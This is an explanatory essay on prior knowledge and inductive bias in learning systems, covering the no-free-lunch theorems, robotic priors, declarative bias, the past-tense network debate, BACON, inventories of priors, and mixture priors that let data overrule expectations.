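# Prior knowledge in learning systems: stating it, letting data overrule it, and checking that it does not contain the answer

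## Why every learner needs prior knowledge, and when that knowledge becomes the answer

In machine learning, a program works out how to do a task from data instead of following steps that a programmer wrote for that task. The data never cover every case the program will meet. Ten thousand photographs labelled "chair" or "no chair" do not logically determine the label of the next photograph. To choose a label, the program, or learner, also needs a *prior*, which is anything that makes it favour some answers over others before it sees the data for the task.

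In statistics, a prior is a probability distribution over the possible answers. Jonschkowski (2018), in the doctoral thesis *Learning Robotic Perception Through Prior Knowledge*, uses the word more broadly, for any knowledge about a class of problems that is available before the data of a particular problem. The broader sense suits real systems better, because priors are often implicit in the details of a learning algorithm and not written down as probabilities. Machine-learning researchers also use the term *inductive bias*, which covers priors of every kind, including those in the data representation, the model architecture and the training procedure. In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples, a definition that Gordon and desJardins later quoted and broadened in a survey.

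The *hypothesis space* is the set of answers a learner can reach. For a program that fits a straight line to points on a graph, the hypothesis space is all straight lines, so the program will return a straight line even if the points lie on a circle.

### Labels, rewards and earlier training

In *supervised learning*, the learner receives inputs with their correct outputs, called labels, and has to find a function that also gives correct outputs for new inputs. Jonschkowski compares this to preparing for a written driving test with correctly completed practice papers.

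In *reinforcement learning*, an agent acts and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing, but nobody gives it the correct answers. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing actions from what it observes, and an *episode* is one run of the task from a starting state to a stopping point. In the driving-test comparison, the learner now fills in the practice papers herself and gets back only her score. The method suits tasks where labels are hard to get. A 2017 blog post, *The Inverse Relation Between Prior Information And Intelligent Behaviour*, gives the example of grasping a bottle, where nobody knows the right motor voltage for each instant but anyone can state the goal.

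*Pretraining* comes before either of these. Developers train a model on a large, general body of data, such as text from the internet, and then apply it to a particular task. Whatever the model learned in pretraining is a prior for that task, and it can be enormous.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets different groups compare their systems. A high score is evidence that a system can do the tasks, but much weaker evidence about where the ability came from.

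*Bayes' rule* is the standard formula for combining a prior with data. For a hypothesis H and data D:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

P(H) is the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the data, P(D | H) is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, and P(D) scales the results so that the probabilities of all the hypotheses add up to one. The result, P(H | D), is the *posterior*. A hypothesis that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the data, because zero multiplied by any number is zero.

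### Mitchell's argument, counted out

Mitchell's 1980 report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, contains the classic argument that a learner cannot generalize from data alone, without priors. A learner with no preferences admits every possible rule and discards those that contradict its examples. For any case outside the examples, half of the remaining rules give one label and half give the other, so the learner can only repeat the labels it has received.

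*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) uses an example small enough to check by hand, in which a learner has to predict whether a bowl of oatmeal is tasty. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or odourless, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of bowl. A rule assigns "tasty" or "not tasty" to each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

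Now let the learner taste five of the eight. The four cold bowls are all bad, and the hot, dull, odourless one is tasty. Each label halves the number of rules still standing, from 256 to 128, 64, 32, 16 and finally 8. These are the eight, with what each one predicts for the three bowls nobody has tasted:

| Surviving rule: a bowl is tasty if it is hot and... | Hot, dull, reeking | Hot, bright, odourless | Hot, bright, reeking |
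|---|---|---|---|
| (no further condition) | tasty | tasty | tasty |
| not both bright and reeking | tasty | tasty | not |
| dull or reeking | tasty | not | tasty |
| dull | tasty | not | not |
| bright or odourless | not | tasty | tasty |
| odourless | not | tasty | not |
| both bright and reeking, or neither | not | not | tasty |
| dull and odourless | not | not | not |

Every column splits four to four. A Bayesian who began with probability 1/256 on each rule now has 1/8 on each of these, and still gives every untasted bowl a 50% chance of being tasty, as before the first spoonful. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows that the same thing happens at any size. With n possible inputs, k possible labels and m inputs already seen, kⁿ⁻ᵐ rules survive, and exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of them give each label to any unseen input.

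The five labels support the top and bottom rows of the table equally well. Most people will want to pick the top row because "hot bowls are tasty" seems like a natural conclusion. They may well be right, but their preference comes from what they already believed rather than from the labels.

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that the same count applies even if the person learned that preference from earlier breakfasts, because learning which priors work is itself a learning problem. They illustrate this with a toy version of evolution, in which each creature in an infinite population is wired to compute some function on the numbers 0 to 18. Each day the creatures are tested on one number, and those that give the wrong output die. After three days, every survivor has given three correct answers, but if the original population contained every function in equal proportion, their survival rate on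 day four is still no better than chance. Selection only produces creatures that generalise if some functions were already more common than others in the starting population, as was plausibly the case in biology, where molecules form simple circuits more readily than complicated ones.

### How a prior can hand over the answer

So the learner needs a prior, but too much of one causes trouble. Suppose the eight bowls are again unlabeled, but the hypothesis space contains only two rules: "hot bowls are tasty" and "bright bowls are tasty". Tasting a hot, dull bowl is enough to choose between them, because the two rules make different predictions about it. A cold, dull bowl would not help, since both rules predict that it is bad. If one of the two rules is true, the learner can use that single label to classify the other seven bowls correctly without tasting them.

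If the space contains only the rule "hot bowls are tasty", the learner needs no data. If that rule is correct, the learner scores 100% from the first day. Nobody could tell from the final score alone whether the program had learned the rule, but whoever chose the space did all the work of finding the answer. Ebtekar and colleagues remark that many students imagine choosing such a one-member space when they first meet learning theory.

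Most real priors lie between treating all 256 rules as equally likely and allowing only one. Suppose the designer puts half the probability on "hot bowls are tasty" and spreads the other half evenly over the remaining 255 rules. Before any tasting, this learner already gives the hot, dull, reeking bowl about a 75% chance of being tasty. After the same five labels as before, Bayes' rule raises the favoured rule from 50% to about 97%, and the chance that the bowl is tasty to over 98%. The data eliminated 248 rival rules, but the prior also mattered, because the same data left the unbiased learner at 50%. If the bowl then turns out to be bad, the favoured rule drops to zero and the four surviving rules share the probability equally.

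The size of a hypothesis space alone doesn't show whether it reflects a good guess or a planted answer. Ebtekar and colleagues take an unknown function on the numbers 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps around at 19, and reveal that it sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The natural guess is f(x) = x, which sends 0 to 0. The function x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) fits the three observations just as well, but sends 0 to 9. The natural guess belongs to the family ax + b, and the other function belongs to the family x³ − 4x² + ax + b. Each family has 361 members. If the truth is the cubic, the second family is the better one to start from, and the first will fail. The second family looks rigged because its leading terms came from a formula built around the three observations, but the mathematics alone doesn't show that without knowledge of how the designer arrived at the family.

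### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, generalized this kind of counting into what is now known as the no-free-lunch theorem. The theorem concerns error on cases outside the training data, counting each wrong answer as one and each right answer as zero. Loosely put, for any two learning algorithms A and B, there are "as many" possible truths for which A does better than B as there are for which B does better than A. In the oatmeal example, every learner gets 50% of the untasted bowls right when averaged over all 256 rules.

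Wolpert's own, more surprising example compares two ways of choosing an algorithm. Both hold back part of the data and test several algorithms on it, but cross-validation, which is commonly used, keeps the one that does best, while anti-cross-validation keeps the one that does worst. The two methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible truths.

How well a learner performs depends on how closely its assumptions match the problems it is used on. The No Free Lunch theorems do not prove that all algorithms are equally good, or that every new problem needs its own tailor-made learner, though people have sometimes read them that way. Wolpert wrote in the 1996 paper that he was not claiming that algorithms are equivalent in practice, and *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) repeats that the theorems are not an argument for believing in a uniform distribution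 over problems.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald go further and object to the averaging itself. Weighting all 256 rules equally assumes that past bowls carry no information about future ones. Learning is impossible under that assumption, so all learners do equally badly. They see no reason to accept it. Without it, the theorem weakens to the claim that every algorithm that takes in only data does poorly in some situation where another algorithm does well. This still shows that every such algorithm has a bias. They add that many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a model that the user picks, so the bias is explicit in the choice of model.

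Evidence also suggests that real problems look nothing like a uniform draw. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues showed in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) that the labels in real datasets compress well, which random labels almost never do. They also rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images and fed them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still generalised, and the researchers proved error bounds that accounted for most of the performance. They concluded that a single flexible learner with a preference for simple answers can serve many fields.

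That seems right, but a preference for simple answers is still a prior, as Wolpert points out in reply to earlier arguments of this type. It is also vaguer than it looks. Jonschkowski asks how the sequence 1, 2, 4, 7 continues. Adding one more each time gives 11. Adding the previous two numbers plus one gives 12, and adding the previous three gives 13. The digits 1, 2, 4, 7 also occur in a row in the decimal expansion of π, where the next digit is 6. Which of these is simplest depends on the language used to write them down. Saying only that the world is simple doesn't help much either. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) grants that the success of machine learning might be evidence for a simple world, but objects that this inference runs in the wrong direction when the success is what needs explaining.

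### Three questions to ask of a prior

Every learner has a prior, so finding one in a system is not an objection to the claim that it learned. It is more useful to ask whether the prior is stated, so that other people can read, change or remove it; whether data can overrule it; and how much of the answer it contains. These questions are easy to confuse, but a prior can do well on one and badly on another.

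Suppose the oatmeal program explicitly assumes that smell makes no difference. This cuts the 256 rules to 16, which still leaves plenty to learn. But if the hot, dull, odourless bowl is tasty and the hot, dull, reeking one is not, none of the 16 rules fits both facts, and further tasting won't restore the excluded rules. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, described this difficulty in programs with a fixed language for expressing concepts. An unsuitable language may make the right concept impossible to describe, and so impossible to learn. They proposed letting the program extend its language. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, prefers to keep every answer available and only penalize some of them.

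The half-weight on "hot bowls are tasty", by contrast, is stated, and one bad hot bowl overrules it, but it contains a large part of the answer. A designer could raise the weight to 99.9% and still say truthfully that the data could overrule it. Ebtekar and colleagues state this worry formally. In their version, one predictor can beat a certain ideal learner only to the extent that it "knew the answer" beforehand.

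The answer can get into a learning system through its data. *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* describes a program that used a few simple heuristics to find laws in numbers, including versions of the ideal gas law and Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the sun to the length of its year. The heuristics were general and open to inspection. *High-level perception, representation, and analogy* (Chalmers, French and Hofstadter, 1992) uses BACON as an example of research that starts from hand-coded representations and so skips the stage at which a mind makes sense of raw material. Kepler had many kinds of data and many ways to read them, so choosing the quantities that belong in the law was part of his discovery. A program that is given those quantities has less to discover.

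People disagree about how much knowledge a prior should contain. The 2017 blog post argues that the more human knowledge designers build in, the less adaptive the system becomes, because people don't understand their own skills well enough to write them down. Jonschkowski argues that robots need more built-in knowledge about physics and their tasks, and reports that it made learning more efficient and improved generalisation in all three of his perception problems. The counting argument rules out only having no prior knowledge at all. How much to include depends on the builder's goal. Someone who needs a robot to pick objects off a shelf soon should build in everything they know, while someone who wants to show that a robot can learn to pick up objects has a reason to build in less.

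Designers of learning systems need to know what prior knowledge they put in, which is harder than it sounds. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026), a paper on AI in fundamental physics, treats how explicit a bias is as the designer's choice, but designers can't make explicit what they haven't noticed. Goldblum and colleagues found that randomly initialised language models favour simple sequences even before training, though nobody wrote that preference into them. The builders of AM, an early program for learning by discovery, took years to see where its success had come from. They had credited its many heuristics and expected it to discover new heuristics in the same way, which proved much harder than they had thought. Looking back after seven years, Lenat and Brown stressed in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* the crucial role of representation, the form in which the program expressed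 its ideas.

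## Listing the priors in a learning system

An inventory of priors lists every choice that makes the learner favour some answers over others, along with where each choice came from and what would show it to be wrong. Such an inventory can shorten the kind of search that took AM's builders years.

A learning system's priors are hard to list because, as Jonschkowski complains, many are left unstated in the details of algorithms. Almost every method assumes that a fixed-length list of numbers can describe each case, that training and test cases come from the same source, and that similar inputs have similar outputs. Papers rarely state these assumptions, and any of them can be false.

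A written list also makes gaps visible. When Jonschkowski collected the standard priors, he noticed that they all describe the world as seen by an observer who has no task and never touches anything. Robots have tasks and can move objects, so the standard list left out a class of useful assumptions.

### One assumption in four places

Jonschkowski divides a learning method into data, hypothesis space, objective and optimiser. The *objective*, or loss function, measures how badly a candidate answer does. The *optimiser* is the procedure that looks for an answer with a low loss. The usual one is gradient descent, which repeatedly makes a small change to the answer in whichever direction lowers the loss fastest.

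His example is a program that separates two classes of points with a straight line. Each point has two measurements, x₀ and x₁, and the program computes b + w₀x₀ + w₁x₁, putting the point in one class if the result is positive and in the other if it is negative. Learning means finding good values for b, w₀ and w₁. Suppose the designer knows that x₁ is irrelevant. There are four ways to tell the program:

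1. Delete x₁ from the data.
2. Restrict the hypothesis space to lines with w₁ = 0.
3. Start w₁ at zero and forbid the optimiser to change it.
4. Add a penalty, λw₁², to the loss, where λ sets how much the penalty counts.

The first three are hard constraints and lead to exactly the same line. The fourth is a soft preference, so the program can still use x₁ if that improves the fit by more than the penalty. The knowledge helps most when data are scarce. With 100 training points it brings the learned line much closer to the true one, but with 1,000 points it matters less.

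Someone who inspected only the hypothesis space would miss three of these four versions. The hard versions also differ in whether someone can check them later. If x₁ is still in the data file, anyone can plot the program's errors against it to test the assumption that it is irrelevant, but they can't do this if the designer deleted the column.

### What to write down

To make the inventory, follow the data from the sensor or spreadsheet to the final answer and stop wherever somebody made a choice. For each choice, record:

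1. What it assumes, phrased as a statement about the world that could be false. "We shrank the images to 16 × 16 pixels" describes some code. "No detail finer than that matters for the task" is an assumption.
2. Where it came from. It might be physics, the designer's knowledge of this particular task, a software default, or trial and error on labelled examples. Trial and error deserves the most suspicion, since a setting that somebody kept because it gave the right answers carries information about those answers.
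3. Whether it is hard or soft. The test is whether any amount of data could bring back the answers it disfavours.
4. What observation would count against it. If nobody can think of one, either the assumption is too vague or the system discards the data that would test it.

### Where to look

The first prior to list is the input representation, which can contain a lot of prior knowledge. In the 2015 Amazon Picking Challenge, robots had to find and pick twelve products from the bins of a warehouse shelf. Jonschkowski's team knew the shelf and the 25 possible products, and knew that each bin held between one and four of them. They gave their program features such as a pixel's position in the shelf. In the competition, the program located all twelve targets, the robot picked ten, and the team beat 25 others. In tests that Jonschkowski cites, a standard object-detection algorithm reached 32% accuracy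 in this setting and 60% after tailoring.

The contest rewarded picking, so there was nothing wrong with using that knowledge. In *Robot learning with strong priors*, Wang (2020) defends the general policy because strong assumptions about the structure of a robot's model made it possible to solve long manipulation problems that could not be solved before. But a reader who took the Amazon result as evidence of general object recognition would be badly misled, and a list of the system's priors would prevent that.

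The next prior is the choice of hypothesis space, which in a neural network depends on the architecture. A convolutional network applies the same small filters all over an image, which amounts to assuming that a cat on the left looks like a cat on the right. A designer can express the same assumption through the training data instead, by adding shifted copies of every picture. This takes more computation because the network has to learn the symmetry, but it makes the symmetry a soft preference rather than a hard constraint.

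The objective often contains terms that don't measure fit to the data, such as the penalty on w₁. Priors in the optimiser are easier to overlook because its settings look like engineering choices. Gradient descent finds a low point near where it started, so anyone who uses it assumes that nearby low points are about as good as the lowest one. Small starting weights and early stopping both favour simple answers.

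The inventory should say who or what selected the training cases. A robot that explores at random learns about the places that random moves reach. Designers can also help the system by choosing convenient rewards or starting states in its environment, and the inventory should include those choices.

Pretraining is the hardest entry to fill in, because nobody can list everything a large model absorbed. The entry can still record where the model came from and what was done to it afterwards. The prior is hard if the designer freezes the pretrained part, because the rest of the system cannot recover information that part discards, and soft if training continues through the whole model. Prompts, the instructions a pretrained model receives along with a task, also need an entry, because they can contain much of the designer's own knowledge.

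The last priors to list are the settings. A designer who tries thirty values of λ and keeps the one that scores best on labelled examples has learned something from those labels, even if the training program never used them. The inventory should include the number of values tried and the data used to choose between them.

### Physics written as a loss

Jonschkowski's own robotic priors are examples of explicit entries. His robot receives a camera image of 768 numbers and has to reduce it to a handful, called the *state*, that contain what it needs for choosing an action. It has to do this without being given the correct state. His idea is that the state should roughly obey physical laws because it describes something in the physical world.

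He proposes five priors. Only a few properties of the world matter for a task (simplicity). They change gradually (temporal coherence). The same action changes them by the same amount (proportionality). Together with the action, they determine the reward (causality) and also what happens to them next (repeatability). He implements simplicity by fixing a small number of state dimensions, and the other four as loss terms. Write sₜ for the state at time t, Δsₜ for the change sₜ₊₁ − sₜ, and ‖·‖ for the length of a vector. Three of the terms are then:

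Temporal coherence: the average of ‖Δsₜ‖²

Causality: the average of exp(−‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖²), over pairs of moments i and j at which the robot took the same action but got different rewards

Repeatability: the average of exp(−‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖²) × ‖Δsᵢ − Δsⱼ‖², over pairs at which it took the same action

The causality term is the least obvious. Suppose the robot drives forward twice and gets a reward of 10 the first time and nothing the second. Something relevant must have differed, so the two states should differ too. If they are identical, the penalty for the pair is exp(0) = 1. It falls to about 0.37 at a distance of 1 and about 0.02 at a distance of 2.

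The terms work only in combination. If every image produced the same state, the state would never change, and the losses for temporal coherence, proportionality and repeatability would all be zero. Only the causality term would penalize this. But causality compares only immediate rewards, and most positions in a room give no reward. Repeatability helps distinguish those positions. If a move from one spot reaches the rewarded area and the same move from another spot doesn't, the two moves have different results, so the starting points need different states too.

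Each prior has exceptions. A robot that drives into a wall stays where it is, which violates proportionality. Two places that look alike can give different rewards, which violates causality, and motors with random errors violate repeatability. All of these occurred in Jonschkowski's experiments. They did little harm because the method treats the priors as soft constraints and looks for the state that fits them best overall.

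In the main simulated test, a robot had to drive to one corner of a square room with differently coloured walls. It got a reward of 10 for each time step it spent near the corner and −1 for touching a wall. Seven coloured shapes moved on the floor and walls as distractors. After every 500 steps of mostly random exploration, the robot learned a mapping from images to five state numbers and then a policy based on those numbers. Jonschkowski tested each policy over 20 episodes of 50 steps, repeated this cycle until the robot had explored for 7,500 steps, and ran the whole experiment ten times.

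With the robotic priors, the robot eventually earned a reward of about 430 per episode, equivalent to reaching the corner in seven steps without hitting a wall. When the same reinforcement-learning method worked directly on the pixels, the robot usually turned on the spot or didn't move. Two standard ways of compressing images, one that keeps the directions of greatest variation and one that keeps slowly changing features, produced rewards between these two results. A robot given its true position and heading, in a room without distractors, reached the corner only about one step sooner than the robot with the priors.

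The pixels failed because they were a poor measure of how close two positions were. When Jonschkowski looked up one image's nearest neighbours in pixel space, they came from quite different parts of the room and matched because the distractors happened to line up. In the learned state space, the nearest neighbours came from similar positions.

According to a footnote in the thesis, the distractors had the same amounts of green and blue as their backgrounds, so a mapping could ignore them by ignoring red. This doesn't explain the whole advantage, since the two compression methods worked from the same images and could have ignored red as well. But it does mean the simulation tested whether the priors could pick out a good simple mapping in a room where the designer had made sure one existed. A real robot later learned the task in about 50 minutes with a person walking around as the distractor.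 That result is more reassuring, though the test consisted of five runs and Jonschkowski had adjusted the cameras to make the coloured walls stand out.

### Priors that the learner reads as input

The loss terms are explicit, but changing them means changing the program. Research on *declarative bias*, which began in 1987, instead put the prior in a separate text that the learner takes as input along with the examples. This research is part of what is now usually called inductive logic programming, in which both the examples and the learned rules are statements in formal logic.

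Russell and Grosof (1990), in *Declarative Bias*, show that committing to a hypothesis space is equivalent to believing a certain logical sentence. In the oatmeal example, the assumption that smell makes no difference becomes the sentence "any two bowls with the same temperature and brightness are equally tasty". From this sentence and the fact that one hot, dull bowl is tasty, we can deduce that every hot, dull bowl is tasty. Four tastings, one for each combination of temperature and brightness, are then enough to determine which of the eight kinds of bowl are tasty. Under the stronger sentence "any two bowls with the same temperature are equally tasty", two tastings are enough.

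The sentence limits the rules the learner can consider, as a restricted hypothesis space does, but people can read and edit it. When two bowls that differ only in smell turn out differently, the program can report which assumption failed and on which bowls. A learner with the same restriction hidden in its code would just fail to find a rule.

In *A Sketch of Autonomous Learning using Declarative Bias* (Russell and Grosof, 1990), the system derives its own bias from what it already knows about the domain, so the inventory's origin column lists that background knowledge as the source. *Declarative Bias for Structural Domains* (Grosof and Russell) extends the approach to concepts that depend on how an object's parts relate to each other.

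A readable prior can still contain the answer. *Grammatically biased learning* (1991) describes a system that learns if-then rules and takes as input a grammar for the rules it may consider. Such a system might be used to learn that X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of Z and Z is a parent of Y. With three variables, there are nine possible conditions of the form "A is a parent of B", including ones like "X is a parent of X", and so 36 ways to choose two. A grammar that allows any two conditions leaves all 36 candidates, while one that requires a chain from X through Z to Y leaves only the correct rule. The grammar can be anything from a few constraints on how terms may combine to a theory already close to the target, but anyone can read it and see which it is.

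### The past-tense network

A declared prior has to be written in some vocabulary, and the choice of vocabulary can supply much of the answer. Two well-known disputes were about this.

English-speaking children often say "went" at first, then "goed" for a while, and then "went" again. Many researchers took this pattern as strong evidence that children learn rules and exceptions. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland presented a neural network that turned the sound of a verb into the sound of its past tense. The network had no explicit rules, but it went through a similar phase of errors. It could also produce past tenses for new verbs, so it had not just memorised the ones it was trained on, as Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) emphasise.

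The network couldn't take in words of varying length, so Rumelhart and McClelland cut each word into overlapping groups of three sounds, with markers for the beginning and end. "Came" became start-k-ay, k-ay-m and ay-m-end. They then described the sounds by features such as voicing (whether the vocal cords vibrate).

Lachter and Bever (1988), in *The relation between linguistic structure and associative theories of language learning*, objected that models like this one have rule-based linguistic representations built in, along with arbitrary devices that make them mimic the effects of rules. They called these TRICS, "the representations it crucially supposes". The regular past-tense ending illustrates their concern. It sounds like "t" in "walked", "d" in "begged", and an extra syllable in "wanted", and the choice depends on the last sound of the verb, largely on whether it is voiced. The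 network still had to find that connection, but its input already marked the end of the word and the voicing of each sound.

Pinker and Prince published another long critique in the same journal, partly about the training data. Rumelhart and McClelland had first trained their model on ten common verbs, eight irregular, and then added 410 more, most of them regular. Errors like "goed" appeared just after the new verbs were added. Pinker and Prince argued that children's vocabularies show no such sudden change.

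MacWhinney and Leinbach (1991), in *Implementations are not conceptualizations*, answered both critiques with a revised model and argued that a fault in one program need not be a fault in the idea behind it. Pinker and Prince (1988) had explained in a letter that they never claimed such networks couldn't learn the past-tense rule in principle. They wanted to know whether people learn it that way, which only evidence about people can settle. Much of the later argument was about that evidence. According to McClelland and Patterson's *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*, the rule theory predicts that children acquire the regular ending suddenly and apply it uniformly, while the network theory predicts that they acquire it gradually and apply it unevenly.

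An inventory would list the encoding and the training order separately, and they weaken different claims. The encoding weakens the claim that the network found the patterns of English without help from linguists. The training order raises a more serious objection to the claim that the network explains why children go through a phase of errors, because the designers chose when the mix of verbs would change.

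### The table that BACON received

BACON's rediscovery of Kepler's third law shows the same problem more clearly, because the whole search fits in a small table. D is a planet's average distance from the sun, with the earth's distance as 1, and P is the length of its year in earth years.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
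| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

BACON's heuristics are roughly these: if two columns rise together, try their ratio; if one rises while the other falls, try their product; if a column is constant, report a law. A planet's distance from the sun (D) and its orbital period (P) rise together, so the program computes D/P. D/P falls as D rises, so it multiplies the two and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet.

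The heuristics would be easy to list in an inventory, but the D and P columns are the hand-coded input that Chalmers and colleagues objected to. They suspected that the people who prepared such neat data for BACON had unintentionally used hindsight. They also rejected the defence that a separate module could supply the columns ready-made, because in their view perception can't be separated from the rest of thinking, even in principle.

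They made the same complaint about the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), a program that finds analogies between two descriptions. Its developers, Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998), replied in *Analogy just looks like high level perception* that processes can depend heavily on each other and still be worth studying separately, as the lungs and the circulation are. They also said that SME's inputs usually included irrelevant and misleading material, and that other programs had produced some of those inputs.

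One example is PHINEAS, which used SME to learn physics. It started with no theory of heat and received a description of a hot brick cooling in water. It found a similar case in memory, two liquid pressures evening out, and built a theory of heat flow by analogy with liquid flow. Then it ran simulations to check whether the theory explained the brick's cooling.

Chalmers and colleagues had offered Copycat as a better model. It solves puzzles such as "if abc becomes abd, what does aabbcc become?", and it relies on a table of which concepts may stand in for which, with numerical weights. Its designers set both the table entries and the weights by hand. Forbus and colleagues called this "hand-tailoring of inputs to achieve particular results", the same practice Chalmers and colleagues had objected to in others' work.

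The point about Copycat seems fair, but it doesn't help the case for BACON. The point about inputs from other programs is more useful because it concerns where a representation came from. Someone who built a representation for another purpose is much less likely to have fitted it to this answer. PHINEAS meets that condition only in part, since it still started from a ready-made description of the brick's behaviour.

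Forbus and colleagues also denied ever saying that SME discovered the analogy between the atom and the solar system. They pointed out that discovering it would include thinking of the solar system in the first place, and SME was given both descriptions. Claims about BACON should be similarly modest, because it was also given its two columns.

### An inventory for the navigation robot

Here is the full inventory for Jonschkowski's simulated robot in the room with distractors.

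| Choice | What it assumes | Where it came from | Hard or soft | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input: one 16 × 16 colour image, no memory | A single image shows everything the robot needs | Designer's simplification | Hard | Identical images where the same action earns different rewards |
| Hypothesis space: weighted sums of pixels | A linear formula can extract the state | Designer | Hard | A loss that stays high with more data but falls with a nonlinear formula |
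| Hypothesis space: five state numbers | Five numbers are enough for the task | Designer | Hard | Better driving with more numbers |
| Objective: four robotic priors | The state roughly obeys physical laws | Newtonian physics | Soft | Relevant things that jump about, or actions with erratic effects |
| Objective: penalty on large weights | Simple mappings work better on new images | Standard practice, with the strength tuned on held-out data | Soft | Lower loss on new images without the penalty |
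| Optimiser: small random starting weights, 100 steps | A good mapping is within easy reach of the start | Standard practice | Soft | Clearly better states from other starts or longer runs |
| Training data: nine moves in ten are random | Random moves reach every place that matters | Designer | Soft | Failures in places the robot rarely visited |
| Policy: 100 overlapping regions of state space | Nearby states call for similar actions | Standard practice | Hard at fine scales | Neighbouring states with opposite best actions |
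| Pretraining and prompts | None used | | | |
| Tuned settings: weights of 1, 5, 1 and 5 on the robotic priors | All four priors matter | Designer, to balance their influence on these tasks | Soft | Results that change sharply with other weights |
| Environment: distractors differ from the background only in red | Ignoring one colour removes the distractions | Designer | Hard | Failure with distractors that vary in every colour |

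In the thesis, equal weights on the robotic priors also worked well, so the row for those weights probably contains little of the answer. The linear formula seems less reliable. In a simpler version of the task, a camera above the room gave a loss of 0.52 on held-out data, compared with 0.36 for the robot's own camera. Jonschkowski suspects that no linear formula could recover the robot's position accurately from such coarse overhead images.

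The number of state dimensions affected what the robot learned. In another simulation, the robot controlled one of two toy cars on a track, and the second car was irrelevant. With two state dimensions, the robot learned to represent only its own car. With five, it also represented the other car, because that car's position happened to help explain a few of the crashes. So the robot ignored the second car partly because Jonschkowski had chosen to limit the state to two dimensions.

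## Building priors that data can overrule

Several assumptions in the navigation robot's inventory are hard, so no amount of driving could have changed them. Similarly, under Bayes' rule, no data can change a prior probability of zero or one. The statistician Dennis Lindley therefore advised people to use those two numbers only for statements that are true or false by logic. He called this *Cromwell's rule*, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley suggested giving even the theory that the moon is made of green cheese a small probability, such as one in a million, because someone who gives it zero could not be persuaded even by astronauts returning with samples of the cheese.

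Obeying the rule doesn't guarantee much, though. A prior can give every answer some probability and still take hundreds of trials to budge.

### A grasp that should work 90% of the time

Suppose engineers believe that a robot's grasp succeeds 90% of the time. They can write this belief as a *beta distribution*, a standard probability distribution for an unknown success rate. Beta(a, b) has a mean of a/(a + b), and after s successes and f failures it becomes Beta(a + s, b + f). The engineers choose Beta(90, 10), which has a mean of 90% and counts for about as much as 100 real trials.

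The robot then tries 50 grasps, and 5 succeed. The posterior is Beta(95, 55), with a mean of 95/150, or about 63%. This estimate is strange because it is far from both the 90% the engineers expected and the 10% observed in the trials. If the grasp kept succeeding one time in ten, the estimate would take 700 trials in total to fall to 20%.

Statisticians call this situation *prior-data conflict*, meaning that the data would be very surprising if the prior were right. Under Beta(90, 10), the probability of exactly 5 successes in 50 is about 2 × 10⁻²³. A single beta distribution averages the belief and the data, however badly they disagree.

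A *mixture prior* handles the conflict better. The engineers put 80% of the prior weight on Beta(90, 10) and 20% on Beta(1, 1), a flat prior that treats every success rate as equally likely. Each part updates by addition as before, and Bayes' rule also shifts weight towards the part that gave the data a higher probability. The flat part gave every result from 0 to 50 successes a probability of 1/51, far more than the 2 × 10⁻²³ that Beta(90, 10) gave the observed result. Almost all the weight therefore moves to the flat part, which has updated to Beta(6, 46) and has a mean of 6/52, or about 12%.

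Now suppose the engineers rule out success rates below 80% and treat all higher rates as equally likely. After the same trials their estimate is about 80.4%. Further failures will push it closer to 80% but never below.

| Prior | Estimate before the trials | After 5 successes in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(90, 10) | 90% | 63% |
| 80% Beta(90, 10), 20% flat | 82% | 12% |
| Flat from 80% to 100%, zero below | 90% | 80.4% |

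The exact weight of the flat part hardly matters here. If it were one in a million, as in Lindley's moon example, the estimate would still be 12%.

The method comes from clinical trials. A trial of a new drug needs a control group of patients who don't get it, and earlier trials have often measured how such patients do. Using the old data means recruiting fewer new patients, but the old patients may have differed from the new ones. *Robust meta-analytic-predictive priors in clinical trials with historical control information* (Schmidli and colleagues, 2014) adds a weakly informative part to the prior so that it reacts faster when the new data conflict with the old. With only one earlier study, the prior has the same two parts as in the grasp example. *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* defines the weight on the flat part as the probability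 that the new control group differs systematically from the old one.

### When to make a prior hard

Some priors should still be hard, and a symmetry that the designer knows to be exact is a good candidate. A network is *equivariant* to rotation if turning its input turns its output by the same amount. On a level table, a block that slides north after a push to the north will slide east after the same push to the east. A network with this symmetry built in can learn how the block responds in one direction and apply that to the others without more data.

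Hongbo Wang (2026) trained small networks to predict the results of actions, using examples from a limited range of orientations, and described the experiments in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*. The equivariant network's error was the same in every other orientation, as Wang had proved it would be. An ordinary network trained without rotated examples did about 13 times worse in its worst unseen orientation in two dimensions, and about 17 times worse in three.

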